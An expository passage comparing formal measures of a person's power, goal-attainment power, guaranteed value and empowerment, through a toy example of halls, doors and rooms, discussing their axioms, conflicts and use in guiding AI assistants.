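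Permuted inclusion gives only the weaker prediction because an extra option may not change anyone's choice. Suppose one hall sends B to the red room with probability 1/2, the blue room with probability 1/3 and the library with probability 1/6. A second hall lets B choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same rooms, in that order, and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. With red and blue swapped, the second hall offers what the first does plus one extra option. But people who prefer red to blue will still choose the first hall, and those who prefer blue would choose the second even without the extra option. If the two preferences are equally likely, B is equally likely to choose either hall.

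### Why a single number needs more

Most pairs of situations are not nested in this way. The faulty hall and the hall with two working doors each offer something the other lacks, and swapping labels doesn't make either one nested in the other, so average optimal value and information-theoretic empowerment can rank them differently. Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely if ever face options that the first two relations rank, because almost every choice involves giving something up.

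He also proves that no complete ranking of situations can make the right prediction for every such random agent. With four rooms, his proof compares two halls. In the first, B can rule out one room and then goes to one of the other three at random. In the second, B can name a favourite and goes there with probability 1/2, or to each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent who dislikes only one room does better in the first hall, while an agent who likes only one room does better in the second.

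| Measure | B rules out one room | B favours one room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good room if B likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of a good room if B likes only one | 33% | 50% |
| Information-theoretic empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Average optimal value, independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2), if each goal is one room | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
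| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2), if each goal is any of three rooms | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |

The two halls have the same average optimal value, but their ranking by goal-attainment power reverses when the modeller changes the set of goals. To express power as a single number, the modeller must therefore choose goals or weights, and the features of the halls do not determine that choice.

The modeller also has to choose what to assume about everyone else's behaviour before working out which futures B can achieve. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who would each go along with anything another suggested. Given those dispositions, each friend has absolute power over the toppings. If the modeller instead assumes that the others might insist on something else, perhaps none of them can guarantee any topping.

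Goal-attainment power can violate even inclusion when people make mistakes, because extra doors can lower the score of a B who sometimes picks the wrong one. Oberman suggests that Heitzig and Potham's measures could replace guaranteed value as long as they preserve the ordering. In the hall, this works if B always takes the right door. The core on which the measures agree therefore concerns what B could do by choosing perfectly, and someone who thinks power depends on what B would actually manage to do has a reason to reject it.

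### Two lists of requirements

Oberman begins by stating what a measure of power must be like, as do Heitzig and Potham. Oberman sets four conditions. The measure must not depend on a probability distribution over goals. It must reflect an ability to steer outcomes, not the luck of being somewhere pleasant. It must assign zero power to an AI system whose messages have no effect, and it must assign a system whose advice people always follow the same power as an agent acting directly. It must also give a number for how much a person has lost.

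The third condition is compatible with Heitzig and Potham's axioms, because those axioms concern the power of people, not of the AI system. The other conditions are harder to reconcile with the axioms.

Oberman calculates a person's loss using that person's own original utility function. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom forbids this because it treats all goals alike. Suppose B values the library at 1 and each of three other rooms at 0. If A locks the library, B loses everything by Oberman's standard, but B's goal-attainment power falls only from 2 bits to 1.58. If A instead locks the other three rooms, B loses nothing by Oberman's standard, but B's goal-attainment power falls to 0. Heitzig and Potham's equal weighting also amounts to treating every goal as equally likely, which is close to the kind of distribution Oberman rules out.

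The second conflict is over luck. Heitzig and Potham require a person's capability to attain a goal to be above zero whenever the goal might come about, whatever the cause, and to be 1 if the goal has already been attained. In the hall where all doors lead to random rooms, B therefore has some capability to attain every goal without controlling which one comes about. Oberman's number for a single utility function has a similar problem. If the only door leads to a room that B values at 0.95, B is guaranteed 0.95 without being able to change anything. The full collection of guaranteed values, which is not a single number, avoids this problem because it includes utility functions on which that room is worthless.

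A third conflict comes from Oberman's definition of human power rather than from the four conditions. When A holds a key that A will never use, no measure can both assume the worst, as guaranteed value does, and use the behaviour the modeller expects, as Heitzig and Potham require.

Stating axioms shows which requirements cannot be combined and exactly where critics can object. Someone who agrees with Sen that walking home counts for more than hopping home must reject neutrality but can still accept the logarithm. Proofs can also show what the axioms leave open, such as the exact value of ζ.

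But the choice of axioms can't itself be proved correct. Heitzig and Potham chose neutrality with a robot's limited knowledge in mind, and Oberman chose the worst case to measure a threat. Both fitted a measure to a purpose, as Haugaard recommends, and the two measures can coexist as long as they serve different purposes. The difference between them matters when somebody has to choose one to guide a machine. Suppose an assistant could keep open either the library or the other three rooms. Keeping the three rooms open would give B more goal-attainment power, but keeping the library open would score higher on B's original utility function. B would choose the library today, but might later lose interest in reading and wish the assistant had kept the other rooms open.
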